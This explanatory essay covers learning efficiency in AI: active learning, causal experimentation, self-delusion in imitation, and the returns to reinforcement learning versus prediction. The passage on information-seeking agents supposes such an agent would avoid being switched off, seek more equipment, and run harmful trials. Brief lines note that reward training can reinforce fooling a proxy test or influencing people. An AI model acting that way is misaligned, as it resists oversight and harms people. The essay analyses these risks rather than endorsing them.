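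The number of labels can also rise to $1/\varepsilon^2$ without any noise if none of the learner's rules is correct. Suppose the learner has two rules, each wrong about nearly half of all molecules. To find the one that is wrong less often, it has to sample molecules much as a pollster samples voters in a close election.

These results led many researchers to expect little from active learning in realistic conditions. *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) summarises the earlier work as showing that, with no assumptions about the labels, active learning cannot in general do much better than passive learning. Hanneke has since proved, in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, that the main term in the number of labels is always smaller for active learning, by a factor proportional to the error rate of the best available rule. If that rule is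 wrong 5% of the time, the active learner needs roughly a twentieth as many labels, ignoring constants. This saving is useful, but unlike the saving from halving, it doesn't grow as the chemists demand more accuracy.

Statisticians already get similar gains from adaptive designs, which take more measurements where estimates are unexpectedly uncertain. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* mentions that these designs can improve on an even allocation of measurements by 50% or more.

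The learner can recover the exponential saving if it is allowed to say "I don't know". Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy count each abstention as 0.49 of a mistake, slightly less than the 0.5 expected from a coin toss. For thresholds, the number of labels then grows only as $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$, whatever the noise. For the single molecule, the learner can abstain without running any tests, because even the better answer is wrong 49% of the time. Zhu extends the approach to neural networks. Abstention would suit a question-answering system whose users can investigate the molecules it declines to judge.

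Choosing good questions also takes computation. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) gives a method that needs at most about $\log |H|$ times as many labels as the best possible method, where $|H|$ is the number of rules under consideration. Doing much better in general is NP-hard, so no known fast method does so in every case.

In practice the savings can still be very large. Google researchers reported in August 2025 that they had trained language models to flag problematic advertisements with fewer than 500 examples instead of 100,000. Agreement with human experts rose by up to 65%. The researchers found pairs of similar advertisements that a model had labelled differently and had experts judge them. However, crowd workers had labelled the larger set, so some of the improvement may have come from better labels rather than a better choice of examples.

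### Questions that save computation

Asking questions can make a problem easier even when data are plentiful. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It reads a string of symbols, changes state after each one, and then accepts or rejects the string. A laboratory instrument that responds only to certain sequences of button presses is a simple example.

In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin proved that a learner can reconstruct any such machine efficiently if it can ask two kinds of question. It can ask whether the machine accepts a particular string. It can also propose a complete description of the machine and ask whether the description is correct. If it isn't, the learner gets a string on which the description fails.

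The method works by telling states apart. If the machine accepts "AB" followed by "C" but rejects "BA" followed by "C", then "AB" and "BA" must lead to different states. The learner records such differences in a table, builds the smallest machine that fits, and proposes it. Every counterexample reveals at least one more state, so a machine with 20 states takes at most 20 proposals. The total work is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

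Learning the machine from a given set of examples is much harder, and finding the smallest automaton that fits them is NP-hard. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1989 that an efficient method for merely predicting an automaton's answers from random examples would be enough to break widely used forms of encryption. The difficulty is computational, since a moderate number of random examples contains enough information to predict well.

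Angluin's result is strong theoretical support for the efficiency claim because it shows that choosing questions can make an apparently intractable problem manageable. The result depends on having someone who can spot a wrong proposal, although testing the proposal on random strings is often good enough. The learner needs very little agency, since it fills in a table by a fixed routine and has no preference about which machine it is studying.

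### What only an experiment can settle

Passive records can't decide between theories that differ only about the effects of an intervention, and two variables are enough to show why. Suppose half of all patients have a high level of some protein, and inflammation is common among them and rare among everyone else. The protein might cause the inflammation, or the inflammation might raise the protein. With suitable numbers, both explanations predict exactly the same records:

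| | Protein causes inflammation | Inflammation raises protein |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with both | 40% | 40% |
| High protein only | 10% | 10% |
| Inflammation only | 10% | 10% |
| Patients with neither | 40% | 40% |
| Inflammation after chemists raise everyone's protein | 80% | 50% |

In the first explanation, chance determines the protein level, and inflammation then matches it 80% of the time. In the second, chance determines the inflammation, and the protein level matches it 80% of the time. A million more patient records would leave the two tied. They differ only when the chemists set the protein level themselves. Writing $do(X)$ for setting $X$ by hand, with $X$ for high protein and $Y$ for inflammation, the two predictions are

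$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = P(Y \mid X) = 0.8 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(Y \mid do(X)) = P(Y) = 0.5$$

If a hidden infection caused both, the records could look the same and the prediction would still be 50%. To rule this out, the chemists would have to change the inflammation and see whether the protein level changes too.

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) notes that observations alone reveal causal structure only in a few cases.

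The number of experiments needed can be surprisingly small. Frederick Eberhardt, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines studied systems of $N$ variables with no causal loops and no hidden common causes. They showed that if each experiment can set only one variable, $N-1$ experiments are enough and are sometimes necessary. If an experiment can set many variables at once, the number falls to

$$\lfloor \log_2 N \rfloor + 1$$

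where the brackets mean rounding down. For 1,000 variables, this is 10 experiments instead of 999. One way to do it is to give each variable a different ten-digit code of zeros and ones. The third experiment, for example, sets every variable with a 1 in the third place at random and leaves the others alone. Any two codes differ somewhere, so for every pair of variables, at least one experiment sets one and leaves the other free.

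These numbers apply when each experiment has enough subjects to give a clear result and researchers can set any combination of variables, which is rarely possible with people. Hidden common causes can also require more experiments.

The chemists can plan all ten experiments in advance, but in the search for the toxic dose, a list of doses fixed in advance would need hundreds of tests to match ten halvings. Someone has to intervene to find causes, but the learner doesn't always have to choose each intervention based on earlier results.

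### Mistaking an action for evidence

A system could learn about causes from records of what people did, but Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, warn that it may then misinterpret its own actions. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on records of the expert learns that whichever box gets opened contains the prize, which is an excellent prediction as long as the expert is the one opening it.

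If the model itself has to choose, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then treats its choice as if the expert had made it and predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

The mistake comes from one extra term in the calculation. Let $s$ be the hidden situation, $a$ the action and $o$ the result. A model that treats its action as evidence uses the first formula below, when it should use the second:

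$$P(s \mid a, o) \propto P(s)\,P(a \mid s)\,P(o \mid s, a)$$

$$P(s \mid do(a), o) \propto P(s)\,P(o \mid s, a)$$

The term $P(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the expert would take action $a$ in situation $s$. It is informative about the situation only if the expert chose the action.

Ortega and colleagues also tested a game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the model plays machine 3 and loses, the odds that machine 3 is the best should fall to a third of what they were. But if the model treats its own choice as the expert's, it first multiplies those odds by six, because the expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best. The odds then end up doubled. In one run of 20 rounds where machine 1 was the best, the model played machine 3 in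 all but one round and won only five times. When the researchers made the model treat its actions as interventions, it settled mostly on machine 1 in all three runs.

A language model can make the same kind of error by treating its own earlier answer as evidence that the answer is true. Similarly, chemists deciding whether to order a second batch of a molecule may get an overly optimistic forecast if they ask a predictor what usually happens after such orders, because the people in the records placed theirs after seeing promising private results.

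The problem disappears if the expert has no hidden information, or if the observations soon reveal it. Training can also correct it if an expert says at each step what they would have done, while the model's own choice is carried out. Recorded demonstrations can't provide this, because they don't show what the expert would have done after the model departs from the record. Genewein and colleagues still list as an open question under what conditions a model can learn to plan and act without self-delusion from other people's experience alone.

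Self-delusion affects agents trained by imitation more than it affects predictors. A model that only forecasts what the expert will do next remains correct. An agent that learns from the results of its own actions also avoids the problem, if it treats those actions as its own.

### Learning to experiment from records

The first reply to these limits is that human records already contain experiments. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental for someone who only reads the paper. If the chemists raised the protein level and published the result, a model that reads the report can learn the direction of causation. Text also includes accounts of people fixing programs and machines, often with their reasons.

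A harder test is whether passive training can teach a system to investigate something new. Lampinen and colleagues created sets of five variables, A to E, with different causal links in each set. An expert program changed each variable in turn, worked out the links, and then chose the best action to raise a particular variable. The researchers trained a neural network only to copy the expert's recorded actions.

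D never affected E in the training records, even indirectly, but it was the strongest influence on E in the test. The network had to discover this by experiment and then use it, and it came close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simple shortcuts, such as repeating whatever had raised the variable most. In a version with ten variables, of which five mattered each time, the network learned to experiment on only the relevant ones, even when that combination of variables was missing from its training records.

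They also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. It had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object won a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two of these properties. The model could then experiment and correctly identify the third property when that was the answer, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

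The results fit the warning about self-delusion. The expert program started with no private knowledge of the links, and the learner could see it discover them, so copying its actions was safe, unlike copying the prize-or-frog expert, which knew the answer beforehand.

The causal systems were small and had no loops, and the researchers chose the language model's examples to work well. The expert also tested every variable, a simple strategy that the researchers note is not the most efficient. Lampinen and colleagues don't think passive learning is as good as active learning, and they expect systems with some active training to develop more robust strategies. They showed that a system can learn how to experiment without experimenting during training, though it still has to see the results of new experiments when it meets a new problem.

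### Whether seeking information is a goal

The other reply is that a system can choose good questions without caring what the world is like. One standard rule is to pick the question $q$ with the highest expected information gain:

$$G(q) = H(\theta) - \sum_a P(a \mid q)\,H(\theta \mid a, q)$$

Here $\theta$ is the unknown fact, $a$ is a possible answer, and $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. If the toxic threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a test at 0.5 gives one bit and a test at 0.9 gives only 0.47 bits, because the result at 0.9 will probably be toxic. The first test under this rule is therefore at 0.5, and applying the rule repeatedly produces the halving search.

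The rule favors neither toxic nor harmless results. A system that follows it has only a weak form of agency, as does a network that determines how long it calculates.

Knowledge-seeking agents, as DeepMind describes them, pursue the same aim over a whole future. *AIXIjs* (2017), a demonstration of theoretical agents, defines them as having a utility function that motivates them to learn about their environment. They plan ahead as AIXI does, but they get no outside reward and maximise knowledge instead.

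How an agent defines knowledge makes a large difference to which data it seeks. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) compares agents that seek entropy, roughly unpredictable observations, with agents that seek information about which environment they are in. A faulty detector that produces random static could hold an entropy-seeking agent's attention forever, while an information-seeking agent would lose interest once it understood that the static was random. Both kinds of agent eventually act optimally, by their own standards, in any computable environment without randomness.

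Genewein and colleagues describe several attractive consequences of making an agent seek information. The agent would have little reason to deceive itself, since a false signal stops being informative once the agent understands how the signal works. It would avoid irreversible changes, and it would favour cooperation because it can share knowledge without losing it.

These consequences count against the claim that an information-seeker need not prefer any state of the world. An agent that avoids irreversible changes prefers a world in which its options remain open. It would also have reasons to want more instruments and computers, which can't be shared as freely as knowledge, and to avoid being switched off, since it would learn nothing afterwards. The objective also doesn't penalize harm, so a toxicity trial on unwilling people could score well if it was informative. *MISR* (2024), a set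 of tests of self-reasoning in AI agents, notes that knowledge seeking can be part of power-seeking.

The reply holds for a narrower rule that ranks a fixed list of tests by how much the next result would reveal about the chemists' question. That rule gives no value to the system's survival or to having more equipment later. However, looking only one test ahead can be inefficient. Suppose a drug is safe only for patients who have exactly one of two enzymes, and each enzyme is present in half of all patients, independently of the other. Testing a patient for just one enzyme doesn't change the odds that the drug is safe for them, so the rule gives that test no value, even though testing for both would show whether the drug is safe.

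The chemists could also have the system score pairs of tests. With 1,000 tests there are 499,500 pairs and even more sequences of three or more, so finding the best sequence takes planning. The system can still judge each sequence solely by how well it answers the question.

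## Learning from rewards compared with learning to predict

A drug-research system that chooses its own experiments can learn from the results by training to predict them or by reinforcement learning (RL), which makes rewarded actions more likely. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* calls RL "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. Quantitative evidence supports both claims.

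### How copied behaviour goes wrong

Suppose a laboratory robot learns a 100-step synthesis by predicting what a skilled chemist did at each step. In the situations the chemist's records cover, it picks the wrong action 1% of the time. If a wrong action overheats the flask, the robot has no example to copy, because the chemist never let that happen. In the worst case, it then gets every later step wrong.

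If $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the chemist's own path and $T$ is the number of steps, the classical limits on the expected number of mistakes are roughly

$$\varepsilon T^2 = 0.01 \times 100^2 = 100 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \varepsilon T = 0.01 \times 100 = 1$$

The first limit applies to a robot that only copies records, and the second to a robot that acts while the chemist says at each step what she would have done, as in the training that corrects self-delusion. The second robot sees overheated flasks and learns how to rescue them.

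A limit of 100 mistakes in 100 steps excludes no possible result, and the exact average in the worst case above is about 37. But for short tasks, mistakes grow roughly with the square of the length. The same robot averages 0.53 mistakes in 10 steps and 1.97 in 20, nearly four times as many.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the gap between copying and correction is smaller than these formulas suggest. The classical analysis trains the copier by counting its wrong actions. They analysed a copier trained with the logarithmic penalty, the one that pretraining uses. With $n$ recorded demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ candidate rules for the robot's behaviour, the limits on how much reward the copier loses compared with the expert are roughly

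$$\frac{T^2 \log|\Pi|}{n} \quad \text{(classical)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{T \log|\Pi|}{n} \quad \text{(logarithmic penalty)}$$

For a 100-step task, the classical limit requires 100 times as many demonstrations as the better limit to guarantee the same result. The better limit holds only if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the robot applies one rule at every step, and the candidate rules include the expert's. If the expert's choices are partly random, the quadratic growth can return. Foster and colleagues proved that, when all three conditions hold, live correction can't improve on copying in general without further assumptions about the rules. They also trained copiers on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the copiers didn't lose a larger share of the reward on longer tasks.

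Correction guarantees the $\varepsilon T$ limit only if the robot can recover from a wrong action with little harm. If overheating one flask ruins the batch, for example, knowing what to do next doesn't help much.

Neither remedy uses a reward, since the corrected robot still learns by predicting the chemist's next action. Compounding error is therefore a reason to let a learner act during training, but a weaker reason to train it with RL. RL also trains the robot on its own path, but has the advantage of needing only a score at the end instead of a chemist's comments on all 100 steps.

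### Finding a first success

A learner without an expert must reach a success before a reward can reinforce it. Suppose a synthesis requires 12 choices with 10 options each, and only one combination works. A learner that chooses at random succeeds on average once in $10^{12}$ attempts, which takes about 32 years at a thousand attempts a second. Until the first success, every attempt scores zero, so the rewards don't distinguish one attempt from another.

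Partial rewards make the same task easy. If a test confirms each correct choice before the next one, the learner needs at most 10 tries per choice, or 120 in all. But someone has to know what counts as progress, and a partial reward can mislead, since a route with excellent yields in its first six steps may still fail later.

A learner can also start with good guesses. If it picks the right option with probability $q$ at each choice, it succeeds with probability $q^{12}$:

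| Chance of the right option at each choice | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|
| 10% (random) | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| 50% | 4,096 |
| 80% | about 15 |
| 90% | about 3.5 |

Pretraining can supply such guesses, because chemistry records show which options chemists usually choose. Pretraining can therefore make it routine to solve an RL problem that would otherwise be hopeless.

Current methods of training with rewards depend heavily on the model sometimes succeeding. In one common method, a language model attempts each question 16 times, and each attempt's reward is compared with the average of the 16. If all the attempts fail, each reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. When 1% of attempts succeed, only about 15% of these groups of 16 contain a success. *CoScale-RL* (2026) handles questions that are too hard by first training the model to imitate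 worked solutions, with more solutions collected for the questions the model still can't answer. It uses RL on a question only once the model can sometimes solve it.

### From human games to self-play

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is the best-known success of learning from rewards. It first learned to predict the moves in human games and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were trained without human games and became stronger. In 2017 DeepMind trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design on human games alone. This network predicted experts' moves more accurately than the self-taught one but played worse, which shows that training a network to predict experts' moves doesn't fully train it to play well.

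Self-play avoids the problem of getting a first success, because even two random players produce wins to learn from. A player that faces a copy of itself wins about half the time at every level, so the task gets harder as the player improves. AlphaZero also searched ahead during training, which gave its network better moves to learn from than the network would have chosen without search.

Drug discovery has no opponent of this kind. A random molecule almost never cures a disease, and diseases don't start out easy to treat and become harder as chemists improve. Language models face the same difficulty. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that these models can't yet learn to reason from experience alone, because they have too many possible outputs and an untrained model almost never earns a reward.

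### Answers that are easier to check than to produce

Practice is most useful when checking an answer takes much less work than producing it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some trial and error, but one multiplication confirms that they are 83 and 97. Likewise, running a program's tests takes much less work than writing the program, and verifying a proof by computer takes much less work than finding it.

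A model trained with a checker can learn to solve problems that no teacher can solve. Suppose 1% of its attempts at a difficult proof are correct. Then 300 attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one correct proof, which the checker can identify. Training makes that kind of attempt more likely, so the next success comes sooner. A model that learns only from existing text cannot train on such a proof until somebody writes one.

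A developer could combine practice with prediction by keeping a model's successful attempts and training the model to predict them word by word. According to the essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), this works less well than RL because most words in a successful attempt have little to do with its success, so most of the training goes into incidental wording. A simpler possible reason is that RL also makes failed attempts less likely, while this method doesn't use them. The essay describes its explanation as speculative and gives no measurements that would separate it from the simpler one.

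Many valuable answers are hard to check. It may take years to establish whether a drug helps patients, so developers would have to reward something quicker to measure, such as binding strength in a test tube. RL then reinforces whatever scores well on that test, including ways to fool it.

### How much information a reward carries

RL's main weakness is that a reward says very little. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, learning whether it passed or failed gives, on average,

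$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. The maximum is one bit, when half of all attempts succeed. When only 1% succeed, it is 0.08 bits. A failed attempt also doesn't show what the model should have done.

A model learning to predict text gets feedback at every token (a word or part of a word), which shows it the correct answer. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared this with learning from rewards in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He estimates that for most of pretraining, each token provides about 3 bits of information that the model could not already predict. A reasoning model learning from rewards may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives one reward. That reward provides at most one bit, while the same number of tokens in pretraining would provide about 30,000.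 For tasks that need a million tokens, the ratio is in the millions.

Ord makes a rough check of the estimate of 3 bits per token. He assumes that a model of GPT-4's size has about $10^{12}$ parameters, which could hold about $3\times10^{13}$ bits, and that it was trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens. The model could therefore store about 3 bits per token. The match doesn't show that the model stored all this information, but it makes the estimate plausible.

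Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a model may use only a small part of either signal. Partial scores can also carry more than one bit. Some bits are worth more than others, because success at a task always matters for that task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely matters.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* bases its reply on this last point. Choosing the best of 16 approaches a model already has takes only 4 bits of information, while learning chemistry takes vastly more. RL can therefore improve a strong model quickly, sometimes within ten training steps, but it is still a hopeless way to learn a language from scratch.

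Ten steps can involve a lot of experience, because one step can contain thousands of attempts. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 512 questions and 16 attempts at each in every step. Ten such steps would make few updates to the model but take a lot of computation, with 81,920 attempts of up to 16,384 tokens each.

Ord himself attributes RL's success to its narrowness. RL can take a system far beyond human level in one skill, as with Go, while text prediction teaches a little about everything people write about. If he is right, RL's low information rate would show up mainly as a lack of improvement in areas where developers didn't train the system.

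### What Ord's estimate implies, and where it is weak

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* also estimates the returns to RL from OpenAI's published charts for its o1 and o3 models. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, 100 times as much computation at answer time raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL computation raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that RL computation must increase about 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase at answer time. In OpenAI's chart for o3, a 10,000-fold increase in RL computation raised the score from about 26% to 88%, which fits this estimate.

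A longer version of the argument, *How well does RL scale*, extends the comparison to pretraining. Each new generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining computation as the last. Earlier estimates suggest that matching one of these steps at answer time takes about 1,000 times as much computation, so by Ord's ratio RL would need about 1,000,000 times as much. Developers could make the first large increases in RL because it began as about 1% of training computation. Once RL uses as much computation as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training computation by 5.5.

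Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts the general comparison but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of the o1 chart, and the slopes were estimated from a few points. Better methods can also change the slopes a lot. In one study, a newer RL method gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in computation as a widely used older one. At twice the slope, the gain that took 10,000 times as much computation would take 100 times as much. Epoch AI cautions that the study used much less computation than o1 and o3, so the improvement may not carry over.

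One reader of Ord's essay objected to the link he drew between RL's poor returns and its low information. If RL always gave a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computation as learning to predict, it would start further behind but improve at the same rate for each tenfold increase in computation. The slope would be shallower only if the information rate fell during training, which could happen if attempts got longer. If the length of each attempt grows in proportion to the number the model has already made, 100 times as much computation allows only 10 times as many attempts. This would account for part of the poor slope, and developers could reduce the effect by limiting the length of attempts.

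Another reader argued that RL raises the level a model can reach no matter how long it thinks. Ord agreed that RL lets models make good use of longer reasoning, and he thinks most of RL's benefit comes from this. A developer who wants that benefit therefore has to spend compute on the training and then more on every long answer.

Ord expected growth in computation to contribute less to AI progress. Over the following year, the length of the software tasks that the best models could finish still grew from hours to about a working week, so poor returns per unit of computation had not stopped progress. The public figures don't show how much of this growth came from RL, so we can't use them to determine how steeply performance rises with RL computation.

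### DeepSeek-R1 and copying a stronger model

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, shows how little RL a good pretrained model may need. For a version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied RL directly to a pretrained model, without first giving it examples of reasoning to copy. The model was rewarded for correct answers and learned to reason at length. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the RL training took 100,000 hours of processor time, or 3.75% of the computation used in pretraining.

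DeepSeek then trained smaller models to predict the text that R1 had written. In its tests, this improved a smaller model more than extensive RL on the same model did. The result fits the information argument, because R1's reasoning gives the smaller model a target at every word, while with RL it would have to discover the reasoning from passes and failures. But RL had produced the reasoning being copied, so copying can pass on an ability with little compute only after a stronger model has it.

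Epoch AI notes that models trained heavily on another model's output seem more brittle and do especially well on standard tests, so their scores may exaggerate how much they have learned.

Cheng and colleagues compared the two methods on models from two families, Qwen and Gemma. They trained one version of each model with RL on 48,000 mathematics problems, and another to copy 40,000 worked solutions from a larger Qwen model. Copying damaged more of the models' other abilities than RL did. After copying, the Gemma model got worse in every area tested outside mathematics, perhaps because the solutions came from a Qwen model. The Qwen model lost less, and it did better on a difficult science test after copying than after RL.

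Their explanation is that RL reinforces every method that leads the model to a correct answer, while copying reinforces only the methods the teacher used. A student trained by copying may therefore have to unlearn a method of its own that already works well.

### Whether RL adds abilities

If RL only brings out what a pretrained model can already do, prediction produces nearly all of the intelligence and RL makes it easier to use. Researchers test this with pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts. A problem that it solves with probability $p$ contributes

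$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 1%. Its pass@1 is 15.5%, but with 1,024 attempts at each problem it almost certainly solves both. RL might raise the first success rate to 90% and reduce the second to zero. Pass@1 would then rise to 45%, while pass@1024 would fall from nearly 100% to 50%.

In 2025, Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Given enough attempts, the pretrained models matched or beat the versions trained with RL. The researchers concluded that RL mainly sharpens existing reasoning. Yuan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion the same year, reporting that RL combined pretrained skills into new ones.

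Cheng and colleagues found that RL usually raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on a planning task called BoxNet, which the pretrained Qwen model rarely solved, RL on mathematics problems raised both pass@1, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and pass@1024, from 34% to 51%.

They also compared how the Qwen model approached 240 questions before and after RL, with 16 attempts at each. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the answers after RL used an approach that none of the 16 earlier attempts had used. On one programming question, all 16 earlier answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the later answers used binary search, which is faster.

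An approach missing from 16 attempts may still have been available to the model. If it used binary search 2% of the time, the method would be missing from 16 attempts 72% of the time. Cheng and colleagues accordingly explain their results without assuming that RL creates new approaches. In their simplified mathematical model, RL eliminates approaches that the training problems don't support and keeps the relative frequencies of the rest. Suppose a model uses approaches A, B and C on 10%, 30% and 60% of attempts, and training supports only A and B. On a new question where only A works, its chance rises from 10% to

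$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.3} = 25\%$$

If only C works, the chance falls from 60% to zero. The same process can therefore improve one skill and destroy another.

Shen and colleagues looked for the effect in chess, where they could measure the probability a model gave to every legal move. They trained language models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters, first to predict human games and then to write out possible lines of play. They then used RL on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely.

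Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how low the model's earlier success rate must be for us to say it lacked the ability. If a solution takes four moves and the model initially has a 1% chance of making each one, it finds the whole solution once in 100 million attempts. Nobody could use that ability before RL, but by a strict standard the model already had it. By the same standard, AlphaZero could play Go masterfully before any training, since a random player can also make every winning move. It is more useful to ask how much practice it takes to make a rare success common, which depends heavily on how rare the success was at first.

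### How returns to RL grow with computation

For years developers could forecast the results of pretraining much better than those of RL. Khatri and colleagues narrowed this difference with a study that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They fitted the results of RL on a language model to an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the share of problems that the model solves after $C$ units of RL computation, $R_0$ is the share at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computation that achieves half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. In a run of 100,000 processor hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half.

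A fixed model trained on fixed problems eventually gains little from further RL, but this ceiling isn't a fundamental limit. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that a larger model in the study matched a smaller one with only a sixth of the RL computation.

RL from nothing can also follow predictable curves in some games. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents without any pretraining in Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a survival game. They had pairs of agents play the same levels, counted the higher score as a win, and turned the results into Elo ratings. The fitted curves for the two games were

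$$\text{Elo} = 241\log_{10}C - 3186 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{Elo} = 224\log_{10}C - 1987$$

In either game, an agent trained with ten times as much computation as another should beat it on about four levels in five. Small experiments gave useful forecasts for runs with up to 100 times as much computation, and one such run set a record on Craftax.

The record was only 54% of the maximum score, and both games provide many rewards along the way. In Craftax, the best network size fell over part of the range before it rose again. Zheng and colleagues argue from this that RL won't follow such laws in every environment. If only one of a trillion possible paths ends in a reward, the learner may show no progress until it happens to succeed.

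### When each is cheaper

As a rough guide, practice is worthwhile when it produces a success for less than an expert would charge. If one attempt, including the check, costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, each success costs $c/p$ on average. Suppose an expert charges $50 for a worked solution to a programming problem and an attempt costs 10 cents. At a 5% success rate, practice produces a solution for $2. At one success in 4,096 attempts, a solution costs about $410, and the expert is cheaper. If each attempt is a $5,000 laboratory experiment, a success at the 5% rate costs $100,000, so existing records become very valuable.

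Another advantage of pretraining is that people have already written most of the text. One model can learn from it about thousands of subjects, whereas RL needs suitable tasks and a working check for every skill. RL becomes the better use of resources when the model already succeeds fairly often and its results take little effort to check. It may be the only option when the goal is to outperform everyone whose work is on record.

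This explains why developers now train language models on prediction first and with RL afterward. Learning to predict text makes a model succeed often enough for RL to reinforce its successes, and RL then improves skills that text teaches only indirectly. If RL came first, most of its computation would go to failed attempts.

Shen and colleagues measured how the two stages should share a budget. In their chess experiments, a model's success in predicting human games was a very good guide to how well it would solve puzzles after RL. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL. Their results fit the formula

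$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $L$ is the prediction penalty after pretraining, $N$ is the size of the model, $T$ is the amount of pretraining text, $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the computation spent on RL, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount. Better prediction raises the first term, and more text makes $g$ larger, so each tenfold increase in RL adds more.

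A small training budget should go almost entirely to prediction. For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew, because further training on prediction brought smaller gains. These percentages come from small chess models, so they may not apply to commercial systems. In a test with a mathematics model of 1 billion parameters, better predictors again gained more from RL, but the test didn't examine how to divide the budget.

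Developers may rely even more on RL as they run short of good text. Genewein and colleagues suggest that models could then train on data from their own interactions with simulations and the real world. This would strengthen the claim that agency is the more efficient route to high intelligence, which is weaker today because models still get most of their knowledge from learning to predict. The kind of agency this training favours would depend on whether the reward comes from a proof checker or from a laboratory, where a model could also raise its score by influencing people.

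## Agentic evolution: improving a deployed system with an agent

Natural selection produced human intelligence without any goal or foresight. Organisms varied at random, some left more descendants than others, and useful changes built up over many generations. Developers could improve an AI system the same way, by changing it at random and keeping whatever raises its score. That process needs no agent to direct it, but it can take a huge number of attempts, especially when many changes must be in place before any of them helps.

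### How learning speeds up a blind search

*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) simulates an extreme case. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections. Only one of the $2^{20}$ (about a million) ways to wire it improves the organism's chances of reproducing. A network with 19 correct connections gives no more advantage than one with none, so selection can't favor any organism over another until one has all 20 correct.

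Hinton and Nowlan then let the organisms learn. Each gene includes a connection, leaves it out, or puts a switch in its place. An organism tries random switch settings during its life and stops if it finds the right network. Its offspring inherit its genes but not the settings it learned.

*Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes a model in which each generation has 1,000 organisms and each organism gets up to 1,000 trials. In the first generation, half the genes are switches, a quarter are right and a quarter are wrong. The chance that none of an organism's 20 genes is wrong is $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%, so about three organisms qualify. If one of them has ten switches, each trial has a 1 in 1,024 chance of setting them all correctly, and 1,000 trials give it a 62% chance of finding the network. Organisms that find it sooner have more offspring. By about generation 20, the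 wrong genes have disappeared, roughly 55% of genes are right, and the rest are still switches.

Without learning, evolution never solved the problem. A random search with 1,000 organisms per generation would take about 1,000 generations on average to find the network once. The successful organism's offspring would usually lose it, because they would inherit a mix of its genes and a mate's.

Twenty generations with learning use only 20,000 organisms, but those organisms may run up to 20 million trials in total, far more than there are possible networks. Learning therefore saves time and energy in this simulation more than it saves attempts, since, as Hinton and Nowlan point out, running a trial is much faster and uses much less energy than producing a whole organism.

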